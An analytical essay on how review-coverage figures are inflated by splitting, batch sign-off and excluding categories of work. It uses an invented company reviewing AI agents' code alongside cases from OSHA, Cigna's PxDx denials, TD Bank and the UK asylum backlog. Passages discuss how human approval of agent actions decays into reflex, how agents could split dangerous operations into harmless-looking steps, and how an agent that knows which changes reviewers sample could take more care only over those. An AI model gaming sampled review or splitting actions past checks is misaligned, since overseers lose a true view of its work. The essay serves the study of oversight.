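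*Workplace Safety Enforcement Continues to Decline in Trump Administration*, a critical report from the advocacy group the National Employment Law Project (NELP), quotes an earlier OSHA memo's example of an oil refinery inspection that might take months, yet counted for less than a group of simultaneous inspections on one building site with several employers. NELP adds that inspectors can check several subcontractors on a site within a few hours and record four or five inspections. Inspectors don't have to split the work themselves, because each employer on the site counts as a separate inspection.

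In fiscal year 2016 OSHA began to give inspections weights, which it called enforcement units. It first based them on time, averaging two ratios for each type of inspection:

weight = ½ × (average duration / 36 days + average staff hours / 27.8 hours).

The 36 days and 27.8 hours were the averages for all inspections. A type that lasted twice as long as average and took four times the staff hours would get a weight of 3. In fiscal 2020 OSHA introduced a second set of weights that also reflected its priorities.

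| Type of inspection | Weight, fiscal 2016–2019 | Weight from fiscal 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Significant cases (those with high penalties) | 8 | 7 |
| Safety of hazardous chemical processes | 7 | 5 |
| Ergonomic hazards | 5 | 2 |
| Heat | 4 | 2 |
| Deaths and catastrophes | 3 | 5 |
| Workplace violence | 3 | 2 |
| Combustible dust, or sampling of workers' exposure | 2 | 2 |
| Planned inspections for falls, electrical hazards and moving objects or machinery | usually 1 | 3 |
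| Other inspections | 1 | 1 |

The first system also gave one unit for every nine complaints that staff handled by phone or fax, and one for every nine "rapid response investigations", which OSHA does not count as inspections.

The weights did not lead to a lasting move towards complex inspections. In the first weighted year, the number of inspections fell from 35,820 to 31,948. Inspectors taking on longer jobs could explain the drop, but the number had been falling since 2012. The share of inspections that earned extra weight then dropped from 13.8% in fiscal 2016 to 11.8% in fiscal 2018, according to OSHA (2019). Ergonomic inspections, worth five units each, fell from 69 to 32. NELP blames the administration's priorities and a shortage of inspectors, which a better measure can do little to change. The number of inspectors fell from 952 in 2016 to 875 at the start of 2019.

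Weighting inspections made the decline in enforcement easier to see. Between fiscal 2016 and 2018, the number of inspections rose slightly, from 31,948 to 32,023, while the weighted total in OSHA's summary fell from 42,900 to 41,796 units. Anyone looking only at the number of inspections would have thought that enforcement was holding steady.

The second set of weights shows how a change of weights can look like a change in work. OSHA's 32,005 inspections from fiscal 2016 came to 40,199 units under the old weights and 60,054 under the new ones, an increase of 49%. OSHA said that the old and new units were not comparable. It ran both systems side by side and applied the new weights to earlier years, so outsiders could see how much of the rise came from the weights.

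The revised weights also gave offices a new incentive to do quick work. OSHA's time formula gave planned inspections for falls and similar hazards a weight of only 0.5, but the agency multiplied this by six because those hazards cause so many deaths. An office that cared only about units would therefore do as many of these inspections as it could. Offices do not appear to have done so, since these inspections made up about a third of the total in fiscal 2018, before the new weights took effect, and 31% in OSHA's figures for fiscal 2023.

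OSHA changed the measure again in fiscal 2025, replacing the second system with an Enforcement Impact Index. Under the index, OSHA gives fiscal 2022 a value of 78,156, including 3,165 for investigations. Under the second system, that year's 31,820 inspections had counted as 60,037 units. OSHA's summary for fiscal 2025 reports 30,273 inspections but no weighted total.

A weighting system prevents gains from splitting only if the weights of the pieces add up to the weight of the whole. OSHA's weights did not, because every inspection earned at least one unit. Inspecting five subcontractors on one building site still earned at least five units, so the weights gave refinery inspections more credit without removing the building site's advantage. Line counts do add up, so if the invented company weighted each change by its length, cutting a 200-line change into 12 pieces would produce weights that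 total 200, and coverage would stay at 25%. However, length is a poor guide to risk, and weighting by it would give the company's agents a reason to write long, easy changes.

### Approving an agent's individual actions

The smallest unit in common use is a single action by an agent, such as running a command or contacting a website. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked the user for permission before many such actions. Suppose the invented company's agents ask for permission 40 times per change. Engineers would answer 8,000 prompts a week, and the company could report that a person had reviewed 100% of the actions that needed permission, though reviewers had still read only a quarter of the code.

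People approve nearly all of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%, and Anthropic's August 2026 figure is 97%. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But when Claude presented a plan for a piece of work, users rejected it 39% of the time. A plan is a larger item that a person can judge against what they wanted, although users may also reject plans more freely because asking for a revision takes little effort.

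Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command (the command never ran). Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

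This is strong evidence that people can approve a single action with almost no scrutiny. It may exaggerate the problem, since the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if something broke. Anthropic also had a reason to publish a poor result for human reviewers, because it was announcing that an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, would replace most of the prompts by default. The decline within sessions is harder to attribute to the artificial setting alone, because the setting did not change, but the testers may have become tired.

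Boonstra reports similar behaviour in the Google team, where developers facing a stream of "micro-approvals" for single lines or tool calls began to click "Approve" by reflex. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. A company that adds approvals to show more human control may therefore weaken that control.

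### Approval rates as reviewers gain experience

Reviewers of whole changes may also become less careful with repetition. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, June 2026) tested this with AIDev, the collection of agents' GitHub changes that Duma and colleagues also used. The study selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written changes. Together they had submitted 11,429 reviews over about seven months. A GitHub review can approve a change, request alterations or only comment, and the approval rate is the share of reviews that approve.

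Yu and colleagues sorted the reviews by the reviewer's experience and divided them into ten groups. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first group to 42.4% in the last, with some dips, while the share of reviews requesting changes halved from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

A comparison of each person's earlier and later reviews showed a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Approval rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and did not change for 20%. This comparison is safer because people who review a great deal could otherwise have too much influence on the later groups.

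Yu and colleagues then looked for other explanations. The changes had not become shorter, so reviewers were not just seeing easier work. Reviewers had not become more lenient towards everyone either. Their approval rate for agents' changes rose from 30.7% in January 2025 to 41.7% in July, while their rate for people's changes fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, the last month with plenty of data. When the researchers modelled each reviewer's decisions separately, the number of reviews the reviewer had done predicted approval better than the date did.

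None of this rules out that the agents' code improved. All four main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality over time. Better code would deserve more approvals, and would also explain why reviewers became more lenient towards agents but not towards people. Comparing experience with dates helps only a little, because both increase together for any one person.

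Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most (a correlation of −0.556). They argue that reviewers who had learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code just as closely. But a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to write about, so better code could produce the same correlation.

The median time to a review also grew, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This includes time waiting in a queue, so it does not show that people read more slowly. The researchers suspect that growing backlogs caused the increase. Their results are consistent with habituation but fall well short of proving it.

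If habituation is real, splitting work could make it worse, because a reviewer who used to approve 50 long changes a week would instead approve 600 short ones. The study did not test this, since it measured the effect of experience and the typical size of a change hardly varied.

### The case for small changes

Many engineers would object that small changes are good practice. A reviewer can understand a short change and check it properly, and if it is faulty, the team can remove it without losing other work. Boonstra's account supports this. The original change filled so many screens that no single reviewer could grasp it, so approval of the whole would have meant little. This is one team's experience and not a measurement, but agents make the problem more common by producing large changes quickly.

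Smaller pieces could therefore increase scrutiny as well as coverage. If they allowed the invented company's reviewers to read 250 lines an hour instead of 200 with the same care, 50 hours of reviewing would cover 12,500 lines, or 31% of the week's code. That would be a real improvement on 25%, but far below the 80% the company could report by splitting up only the changes its reviewers already read. Reviewers might also catch more errors in the lines they read, which neither percentage would measure.

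The benefit of splitting is limited because faults can lie in how the pieces fit together. Suppose one change removes a security check from a function because every part of the program that uses it already performs the check. Another change adds a new use of the function without the check. Each looks reasonable to someone who sees only that change, but together they leave the new use with no security check. Twelve pieces form 66 pairs, any of which might interact in this way. A single reviewer who reads all twelve in order has a fair chance of noticing such a problem, much better than that of twelve reviewers who each read one piece.

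Anthropic designed its automated check to stop agents from carrying out a dangerous operation as a series of harmless-looking steps. The check treats a chain of commands as one action, and if an agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the check examines the program.

Interactions between pieces matter less when every piece makes the same mechanical edit, as in the large-scale changes Google divides among the owners of its code. They matter most for connected work, such as the dashboard rewrite Boonstra describes. Reviewers had approved some pieces of that rewrite while related ones were still waiting, and the team could not test it as a whole.

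## Counting one batch sign-off as many reviews

In a batch sign-off, someone selects a list of items and presses a button once, and the software records a review of every item. Unlike splitting, this leaves the items as they are.

In the invented company, reviewers have read 50 of the week's 200 changes and management wants 80%. On Friday afternoon an engineer selects 110 of the unread changes, scrolls through the list for five minutes and approves them all, so

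coverage = (50 + 110) / 200 = 80%.

Five minutes across 110 changes is under three seconds each, compared with an hour for a proper review.

This takes less effort than adding 550 trivial changes, and the engineer could reach 100% coverage by selecting the other 40 changes too. The average review time also hides the batch sign-off, because the company spent 50 hours and five minutes on 160 approved changes, or about 19 minutes each. The average would be almost the same if reviewers had divided their 50 hours evenly among all 160.

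### How Cigna denied claims in batches

The best-known example comes from US health insurance. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described how the insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", in decisions about patients' bills.

PxDx works on bills for treatment a patient has already had. The patient's doctor sends Cigna one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. Software checks whether the diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the procedure medically necessary. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims, who signs the denial.

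The dispute is over what medical directors do before they sign. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors saw no patient records and signed off denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. According to a company spreadsheet, three medical directors signed most of these denials, with 121,000 attributed to one and more than 80,000 and 63,000 to the other two.

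Fifty claims in ten seconds is 0.2 seconds each, a sixth of the reported average of 1.2 seconds. The former doctor may have been describing only the clicking, while the average may include time spent opening lists or pausing over a few cases. ProPublica does not explain how Cigna's documents measured the time. Nobody could have opened a patient's file at either speed. If every batch held 50 claims, the 300,000 denials came from 6,000 sign-offs, and counting each denial as a review would give 50 times as many reviews as sign-offs.

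Cigna had a financial reason to work in bulk. Denying a claim in the usual way, with a nurse screening it and a doctor reviewing it, could cost a few hundred dollars. The tests on the PxDx list typically cost a few hundred dollars too, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay for them. In 2014, it was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the patient's file. Cigna added the test to the list after estimating in a company presentation that this would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million.

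Before PxDx, Cigna paid claims for a test like this without review, at its own expense or that of the employer funding the plan. PxDx replaced those payments with denials that, according to the former employees, were also unreviewed and that could leave patients with a bill. Because of that risk to patients, many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. If Cigna's doctors had spent five minutes on each of the 300,000 denials, they would have needed 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full-time for the two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the team behind PxDx, told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors.

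Appeals catch few of the mistakes. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Across the industry the share may be much lower. Healthcare Dive cites an analysis by the health research group KFF in which members appealed only 0.2% of denied claims in 2021. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor reviewed the case and upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though a deficiency seems hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test, which had found a deficiency. The case shows that a batch denial can be wrong and that an individual review doesn't always correct it.

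### Cigna's reply

Cigna rejects this account. In a press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software that speeds up payment to doctors for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and said it is "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". It said the check happens after treatment and so cannot deny anyone care. It added that most patients do not pay more after a denial, because doctors in Cigna's network should not bill them for the difference.

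Cigna says in a fact sheet that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of its total claims. Doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. Cigna also says that medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match and have no incentive to deny them. *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, an article in the trade publication Becker's, says that mismatched claims go to a physician for individual review, no more than 50 at a time. A spokesperson had earlier argued, in the Becker's article *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, that PxDx leaves medical directors more time for complex cases.

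Some of this does not bear on the complaint. Whether PxDx counts as AI makes no difference to how long a doctor looked at a claim. The 94% is a share of all claims that pass through the system, while the complaint is about the other 6%, which need a doctor. (If the same percentages held in early 2022, 300,000 denials would mean about five million claims in two months.) Neither the press release nor the fact sheet gives a reviewing time to compare with the 1.2 seconds. The limit of 50 matches the batch size the former doctor remembered, so the two sides roughly agree on batch size but disagree about whether what happened to each batch counts as individual review.

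Cigna could more plausibly argue that a mismatch leaves a doctor little to decide. Its coverage policies list more than 200 diagnosis codes that justify a vitamin D test. If the clinical judgement was made when the list was written, a doctor who sees only the codes has little to add, and a treating doctor who used the wrong code can correct it. Meta has approved whole classes of software changes on comparable reasoning. This may be a sensible way to handle cheap tests, but an honest description would then be that clinicians approved the list and software applied it. Van Terheyden's letter carried a medical director's signature, which suggests that a doctor had considered the case, but Muney told ProPublica that no "doc or nurse" reviewed the PxDx claims.

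Cigna also says that Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, uses a similar process. ProPublica reports that Medicare's system stops payment of wrongly coded claims but does not reject claims on medical grounds. Even if Cigna is right, Medicare's use of similar software does not show what Cigna's own doctors did.

### The lawsuit in California

Two Cigna members sued in July 2023, and later versions of the complaint named six. The first named plaintiff, Suzanne Kisting-Leung, had received bills for two ultrasounds. In CBS News' *Cigna accused of using an algorithm to reject patients' health insurance claims*, Cigna said it could not confirm that PxDx had affected either original plaintiff. Cigna turned out to be right about Kisting-Leung, at least.

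Cigna (2024) asked the court to dismiss the case. It called ProPublica's article misleading but relied on the article's account of Muney's views, in particular that PxDx let the company cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny. Judge Dale Drozd granted part of the motion and denied the rest (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025).

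A Cigna medical officer had stated under oath that the company sends a separate letter with every PxDx denial, and that three of the six plaintiffs, including Kisting-Leung, had no such letter. The plaintiffs offered no evidence against this, so Drozd found that PxDx had not reviewed those three people's claims. He also dismissed everyone's claim for unpaid benefits, because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. He let them amend the complaint.

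The plaintiffs did better on the question of who had made the decisions. They said their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna answered that it had kept this promise because its doctors were the ones using PxDx. Drozd held that reading the plan to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with its plain language, even on the standard most favourable to Cigna. At least under plans worded like these, a doctor who only clicks to sign off on an algorithm's decision has not made that decision.

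At this stage of a case, though, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks only whether they would amount to a legal claim. As Courthouse News pointed out in its report on the ruling, that does not decide the merits. In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied most of the allegations, including that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. The main points stand as follows:

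| Point | Status |
|---|---|
| Doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial | Allegation based on ProPublica's report, which Cigna denies |
| Cigna has used PxDx to determine medical necessity for certain services | Cigna admits this |
| PxDx did not review the claims of three of the six plaintiffs | Finding by the judge on undisputed evidence |
| Pushing a button does not satisfy a promise that a medical director will decide | Ruling on the wording of the plans, assuming the allegations are true |
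| Cigna broke its duties to members or California law | Undecided |

The case was still moving slowly in August 2026. In a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that they had questioned several of its witnesses. They asked the court to let them question the last company representative in mid-October and to give the plaintiffs until 29 October to argue that the case should proceed as a class action for other members. The trial was then scheduled for November 2027. The parties are sharing witnesses with a similar suit in Connecticut, filed in November 2023 according to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023). The documents and testimony may show how Cigna measured the 1.2 seconds and what its doctors saw on their screens.

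### Laws that require a review of each denial

Lawmakers can rule out batch sign-off by requiring a separate review for every denial. California already restricted who could deny care when ProPublica published its report. Its Health and Safety Code allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", to deny a request as medically unnecessary. Read literally, the rule restricts only individuals, not software, but the District Court read it as requiring a qualified person to make the decision. Drozd added that, on the plaintiffs' account, doctors spending 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

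California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits an insurer's software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or other qualified professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The law covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, so an insurer could not avoid the law by arguing that its system only matches codes.

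Arizona's House Bill 2175, passed in 2025, requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial individually before the insurer denies a claim as medically unnecessary. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source, which would include a computer.

Neither law sets a minimum reviewing time or defines how closely the doctor must read. A medical director could open 50 files one after another, glance at each for ten seconds and finish in just over eight minutes. An insurer might call that 50 individual reviews, and a regulator would struggle to prove that the doctor had not exercised independent judgement. Repetition makes cursory review more likely, as it seemed to for the testers who approved more dangerous commands later in Anthropic's sessions.

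Still, the requirement does some good by making denials more expensive, which weakens the case for automating them in bulk. It should also leave a separate record for each file, which a court or regulator can inspect. It applies only to denials, so if Cigna pays 94% of PxDx claims automatically, no doctor has to look at those, and patients have little reason to want a doctor's review.

### Screening every shipping container

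Batch sign-off can also happen without a person approving anything, when an organisation runs one automated pass over a list and counts every entry as checked. For example, US Customs and Border Protection describes all incoming sea containers as screened, but it X-rays or opens only a small share of them.

The description is accurate because US law gives "screening" a narrow meaning. The SAFE Port Act of 2006 defines it as a visual or automated review of information about the goods, such as the ship's cargo list. Scanning means using imaging or radiation-detection equipment on the container, and a search means opening it and looking inside. A computer can therefore screen a container by comparing its paperwork with risk criteria while the container is still at a foreign port.

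Even "scanned" can mislead. Nearly all sea containers pass through radiation detectors at US ports, so the agency scans most of them by the statutory definition, but a radiation detector won't reveal counterfeit medicine. In 2007 Congress required equipment at foreign ports to both image every container and check it for radiation before loading, starting in July 2012. It also allowed the Secretary of Homeland Security to postpone the deadline two years at a time, and successive secretaries have done so. The mandate defined the unit, the event and the population about as firmly as a law can, but ports still don't image every container.

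Screening paperwork is a reasonable way to decide which containers to open. Customs officers could not search every container without halting trade, and a search guided by risk should find more than a random one. But "100% screened" misleads people who think it means that somebody looked inside every container.

The invented company could create the same misunderstanding. An automated tool checks all 200 changes for known security flaws in a few minutes, an engineer looks at the summary page, and the company reports that it has "checked" 100% of its agents' work. The tool may well catch flaws that a tired reviewer would miss. But people have read 50 of the changes, and the company should also give that number to a customer who asked about human review.

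### Approving a batch on a random sample

A company that cannot read every change can carefully read a random sample and use what it finds to decide about the whole batch. The sample lets it estimate how many defects the batch contains, which it cannot do by approving the batch with one click.

Suppose a share p of the items in a large batch are defective. The chance that a random sample of n items contains no defect is (1 − p)ⁿ. If reviewers read n items and find nothing wrong, the 95% upper bound on the defect rate is the value of p at which a clean sample would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

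(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For a clean sample, the bound is about 26% with 10 items and about 3% with 100. For larger samples, dividing 3 by the number of items approximates it. The bound assumes that reviewers spot every defect they read. If they spot only half, it doubles.

| Items read, all apparently clean | Upper bound if reviewers spot every defect | Upper bound if they spot half |
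|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 52% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 19% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 2.0% |

The invented company could read 10 of its 110 selected changes in ten hours. If all 10 are clean, up to about a quarter of the batch could still be defective. Accounting for the batch's small size barely lowers that bound, to 27 changes, or 25%. That may be acceptable for spelling corrections but not for changes to a payment system. Instead of reporting 80% coverage, the company should report that reviewers read 60 of the week's 200 changes, or 30%, and that it accepted another 100 because a sample of 10 was clean.

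Sampling saves more work as batches grow, because the bound on the error rate depends almost entirely on the sample size. Finding no mistakes in a random sample of 100 supports nearly the same conclusion about a batch of 10,000 as about a batch of a million. If Cigna's doctors had spent five minutes on each of 299 denials drawn at random from the 300,000, the review would have taken about 25 hours, a quarter of the time they reportedly spent approving batches. If they had found no mistakes, and would have recognised any they saw, Cigna could have said with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the denials were wrong.

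The calculation fails if somebody chooses the sample instead of drawing it at random. An engineer who picks the ten shortest changes learns only about short changes, and an agent that knows which changes reviewers will read could take more care over those. The company also has to decide beforehand what counts as a defect and what it will do if it finds one. In a batch where 20% of changes are defective, a random sample of 10 has about an 11% chance of containing no defects. A team that draws up to five samples and reports only a clean one has a 43% chance of finding one. A team that finds a defect should read the rest of the batch or send it back, rather than draw another sample.

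Sampling is also a poor substitute for individual review when each decision affects a different person. An error rate of 1% across 300,000 denials would mean 3,000 patients wrongly refused payment, and almost none of them would be in the sample. An insurer could use sampling to check whether its doctors review denials carefully, but under Arizona's law a medical director would still have to review each denial.

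## Leaving categories of work out of the total

Leaving a category of work out of the total raises coverage without anyone reading or approving another change, because the number of reviewed items stays the same while the total shrinks. Splitting and batch sign-off instead increase the number of items that count as reviewed.

### The arithmetic

If reviewers have read R of N items and the company removes x unreviewed items from the population, coverage becomes

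R / (N − x).

Setting this equal to the target t gives

x = N − R/t.

For the invented company, x = 200 − 50/0.8 = 137.5, so removing 138 changes from the total is enough to reach 80% coverage. Coverage rises from 50/200, or 25%, to 50/62, or 80.6%. Reviewers have still read 50 changes in 50 hours, leaving 150 unread.

Excluding all 150 unreviewed items can bring the company's coverage to 100%, which adding trivial changes could never do. Each removal also raises coverage by more than the one before, because the remaining total is smaller. The first 50 removals raise coverage from 25% to 33%, the next 50 raise it to 50%, and the last 50 raise it to 100%.

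A real category will usually include some items that people have reviewed. If y of the x removed items were reviewed, coverage becomes (R − y) / (N − x). This is higher than before whenever y/x is less than R/N, meaning that reviewers covered the category less thoroughly than the work as a whole. If the company drops a category of 100 changes, 10 of them reviewed, its coverage rises from 25% to 40%. People tend to exempt work they already thought was not worth reviewing, so even a well-founded exemption will normally raise coverage, and a jump after a new exemption is not evidence of bad faith.

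Exclusion can also hide growth in the agents' output. If the agents doubled their output by making 200 more changes, coverage would fall to 12.5% under the original counting rule, but the company would still report 80.6% if all the extra changes fell into exempt categories.

### Why outsiders rarely notice

Excluding work from the total is harder to detect than splitting it or signing off in batches. Splitting produces a suspicious number of tiny changes, and batch sign-off leaves long runs of approvals seconds apart, but excluded work appears in neither the numerator nor the denominator. A customer who hears that reviewers read 50 of 62 changes has no reason to suspect that another 138 exist. Even a careful audit of those 62 would find nothing wrong, since the changes are real and reviewers spent an hour on each one they approved. To find the missing work, the customer would need a total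 from another source, such as a count of everything the company merged into its product.

How much an auditor could find also depends on how the work left the population. There are three main routes:

- **Exempting a category by rule.** A policy might state that changes to test code need no review. Somebody has to write this down or build it into software, so an auditor can ask to see it.
- **Reclassifying items into an exempt category.** An engineer might relabel a product change as an experiment. The written rule stays the same, but the labels may have a history that an auditor can check.
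- **Never recording the items.** A police officer might not log a crime that a victim has reported, or a developer might paste in code from a chatbot without marking it as AI-written. This leaves an auditor very little to examine.

### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

Banks have to look for signs of money laundering, and large ones rely heavily on software to do it. The software compares transactions with rules, known as scenarios, and raises an alert when a transaction matches one. An analyst reviews the alert and decides whether to take it further. The share of transactions that pass through the software measures automated screening, not human review. But a transaction that never enters the software usually reaches an analyst only if an employee happens to notice it.

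In October 2024, TD Bank's main US subsidiary pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to break anti-money-laundering rules, and its US parent company pleaded guilty to related charges. Both accepted the facts in the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*. From January 2018 to April 2024, the bank's automated system did not monitor 92% of its transactions. There were more than 14.6 billion of these unmonitored transactions, worth over $18.3 trillion.

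TD Bank began limiting what it monitored as early as 2008. After about 2011 it left out most cheques, transfers between accounts at the bank and all domestic payments through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), a network that carries wages, benefits and bill payments. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*, a short summary of the case, describes the exclusions as intentional and puts the penalties at $1.8 billion.

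The unmonitored transactions made up 74% of the total value, so the bank monitored 8% of its transactions but 26% of the money. These figures imply that the average monitored transaction was worth about $5,000 and the average unmonitored one about $1,250. Some of this may be defensible, since a bank has reason to look harder at large payments and many ACH transactions are ordinary wages. The Department of Justice accepts that the unmonitored transactions included both lower-risk and higher-risk ones.

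But the bank did not systematically check whether its exclusions still made sense. In 2012, it raised its risk rating for domestic ACH payments to medium, largely because nobody was monitoring them. Staff proposed new monitoring scenarios for these payments, but an executive rejected them. Another employee pointed out the gap in 2019 and 2020, again without success. Throughout, senior executives expected each department to keep its budget flat from year to year.

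TD Bank also lost track of what it had excluded, according to the *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) from FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that enforces the anti-money-laundering rules. The bank neither admits nor denies the parts of FinCEN's account that go beyond the guilty pleas. An internal assessment in 2017 correctly reported that nobody was monitoring domestic ACH payments. Later assessments listed ACH payments as covered, although the system monitored only international ones, a small part of the total. Nobody had tested which transactions the system was monitoring.

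When a regulator found the gap, the bank said it had historically rated ACH payments as low risk. It later could not find any record of an analysis giving that rating, and neither government account of the case supports its explanation. The Department of Justice says the rating was medium from 2012 onwards, while FinCEN says the bank put ACH in a high-risk group of products in 2017 and lowered the rating to medium a year later.

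When a rule exempts a category of work from review, the organisation can also fail to record that work. In 2019, the bank's investigations unit declared payments through outside apps such as Venmo and PayPal "out of scope", and the bank never created the transaction codes needed to identify them. Without those codes, staff could not easily monitor the payments or count what they were missing. FinCEN puts the total at more than $100 billion.

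Exclusions also made the analysts' workload look more manageable. In 2020, after years of backlogs, the bank changed the rating of its alert queue to "green" in internal reports. Domestic ACH payments raised no alerts, so they added nothing to the queue. When the bank compared its old system with a replacement in 2023 and early 2024, it estimated that it would need almost three times as many anti-money-laundering staff to handle the projected volumes, which gives a rough idea of how much work the gaps had saved.

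The missing ACH and cheque monitoring explains only part of how three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through the bank. One network mostly deposited large amounts of cash. In about 2011, the bank had switched off several monitoring scenarios for large cash transactions by businesses. It intended to adjust them and turn them back on, but left them off until late 2022.

Reviewers may still not look at a category after an organisation puts it back into the population. In 2020, the bank added payments through Zelle, another payment service, to two existing scenarios. One flagged personal accounts that received at least $10,000 within five business days, but the bank limited each personal customer to $10,000 of Zelle payments in 30 days. The bank expected fewer than ten alerts a month, but it still told its regulator that it was monitoring Zelle.

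### The UK's "legacy" asylum backlog

In December 2022, the UK prime minister, Rishi Sunak, told parliament that the government expected to "abolish the backlog of initial asylum decisions" by the end of 2023. According to BBC News' *Government's asylum figures show uncleared backlog* (2024), the government defined this "legacy backlog" as claims made before 28 June 2022 that were still waiting for an initial decision. There were 92,601 such claims in November 2022. The cut-off rule excluded newer claims from the target.

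On 1 January 2024, the Home Office, the department responsible for asylum, announced that it had cleared the legacy backlog. Its own figures showed that 4,537 legacy cases still had no decision on 28 December, when the total backlog, including newer claims, was 98,599. The next day, Sunak posted on X that the government had cleared "the backlog of asylum decisions", leaving out the word "legacy".

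By the end of 2023, 88,064 of the 92,601 claims, or 95.1%, were no longer pending. The exclusion formula removes the other 4,537 from the total, which gives 88,064/88,064, or 100%. Clearing 95% of a large backlog in about a year was a considerable achievement, but the government announced that it had cleared all of it.

In a statement quoted by EIN, a website on UK immigration law, the Home Office said that staff had "reviewed" every case but that about 4,500 complex ones needed further checks. These typically involved people whose claim to be children was still under investigation, people with serious medical problems, and people with suspected criminal convictions. The statement also switched from counting decisions to counting reviews. The target had been a decision on every claim, so a review that ended without one did not meet it.

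Sir Robert Chote, who chaired the UK Statistics Authority, responded in a letter to an opposition MP that most people would take a claim to have cleared a backlog to mean that none of it was left, so it was not surprising that some felt misled (Chote, 2024). He added that there might be "a perfectly good case" for excluding such difficult cases, but the government had not made that argument when it announced the target or when it later clarified the definition.

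Chote's objection was therefore mainly about timing. If the government had said in 2022 that it would exclude cases needing age checks or criminal investigations, people could have debated the exemption before anyone knew how many cases it would remove. By January 2024, the exempt cases were exactly the ones keeping the government from meeting its target.

Leaving work out of the total is more misleading when the excluded cases are the hard ones. A software company that exempts spelling corrections leaves out changes that probably matter little. If it instead leaves out its most complicated unread changes by labelling them "awaiting specialist review", it can report nearly complete coverage while the riskiest work remains unchecked.

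Outsiders could work this out because the Home Office published the number of undecided cases. Chote welcomed that, but criticised the department for giving journalists its press statement in advance without the data, so they could not check the claim in their first reports. TD Bank's regulators had no comparable figure, and the bank's managers did not tell them how large the gaps were.

### New York's law on hiring software

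The asylum target applied to a known population, but nobody outside the companies involved knows how many hiring tools New York City's Local Law 144 covers. The law, in force since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools without a recent independent bias audit. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

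The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. Two employers could use the same software and have different obligations because one says the score is its main criterion and the other says it is one factor among several. An employer can avoid coverage by changing how it describes its hiring process, and no central register lists the tools in use.

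*Null Compliance* (2024) measured the results about five months after the law took effect. Acting as job seekers, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports for 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates for 13 (about 3%).

These low numbers do not prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool or may have decided that theirs was out of scope. Others may have been waiting for an auditor or had posted the audit somewhere hard to find. The study uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. The share of covered employers with a published audit that the students could find was 4.6% if all 391 used a tool that the law covers, and 100% if only the 18 with published audits did. The study could not narrow this range because employers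 decided for themselves whether they belonged in the denominator.

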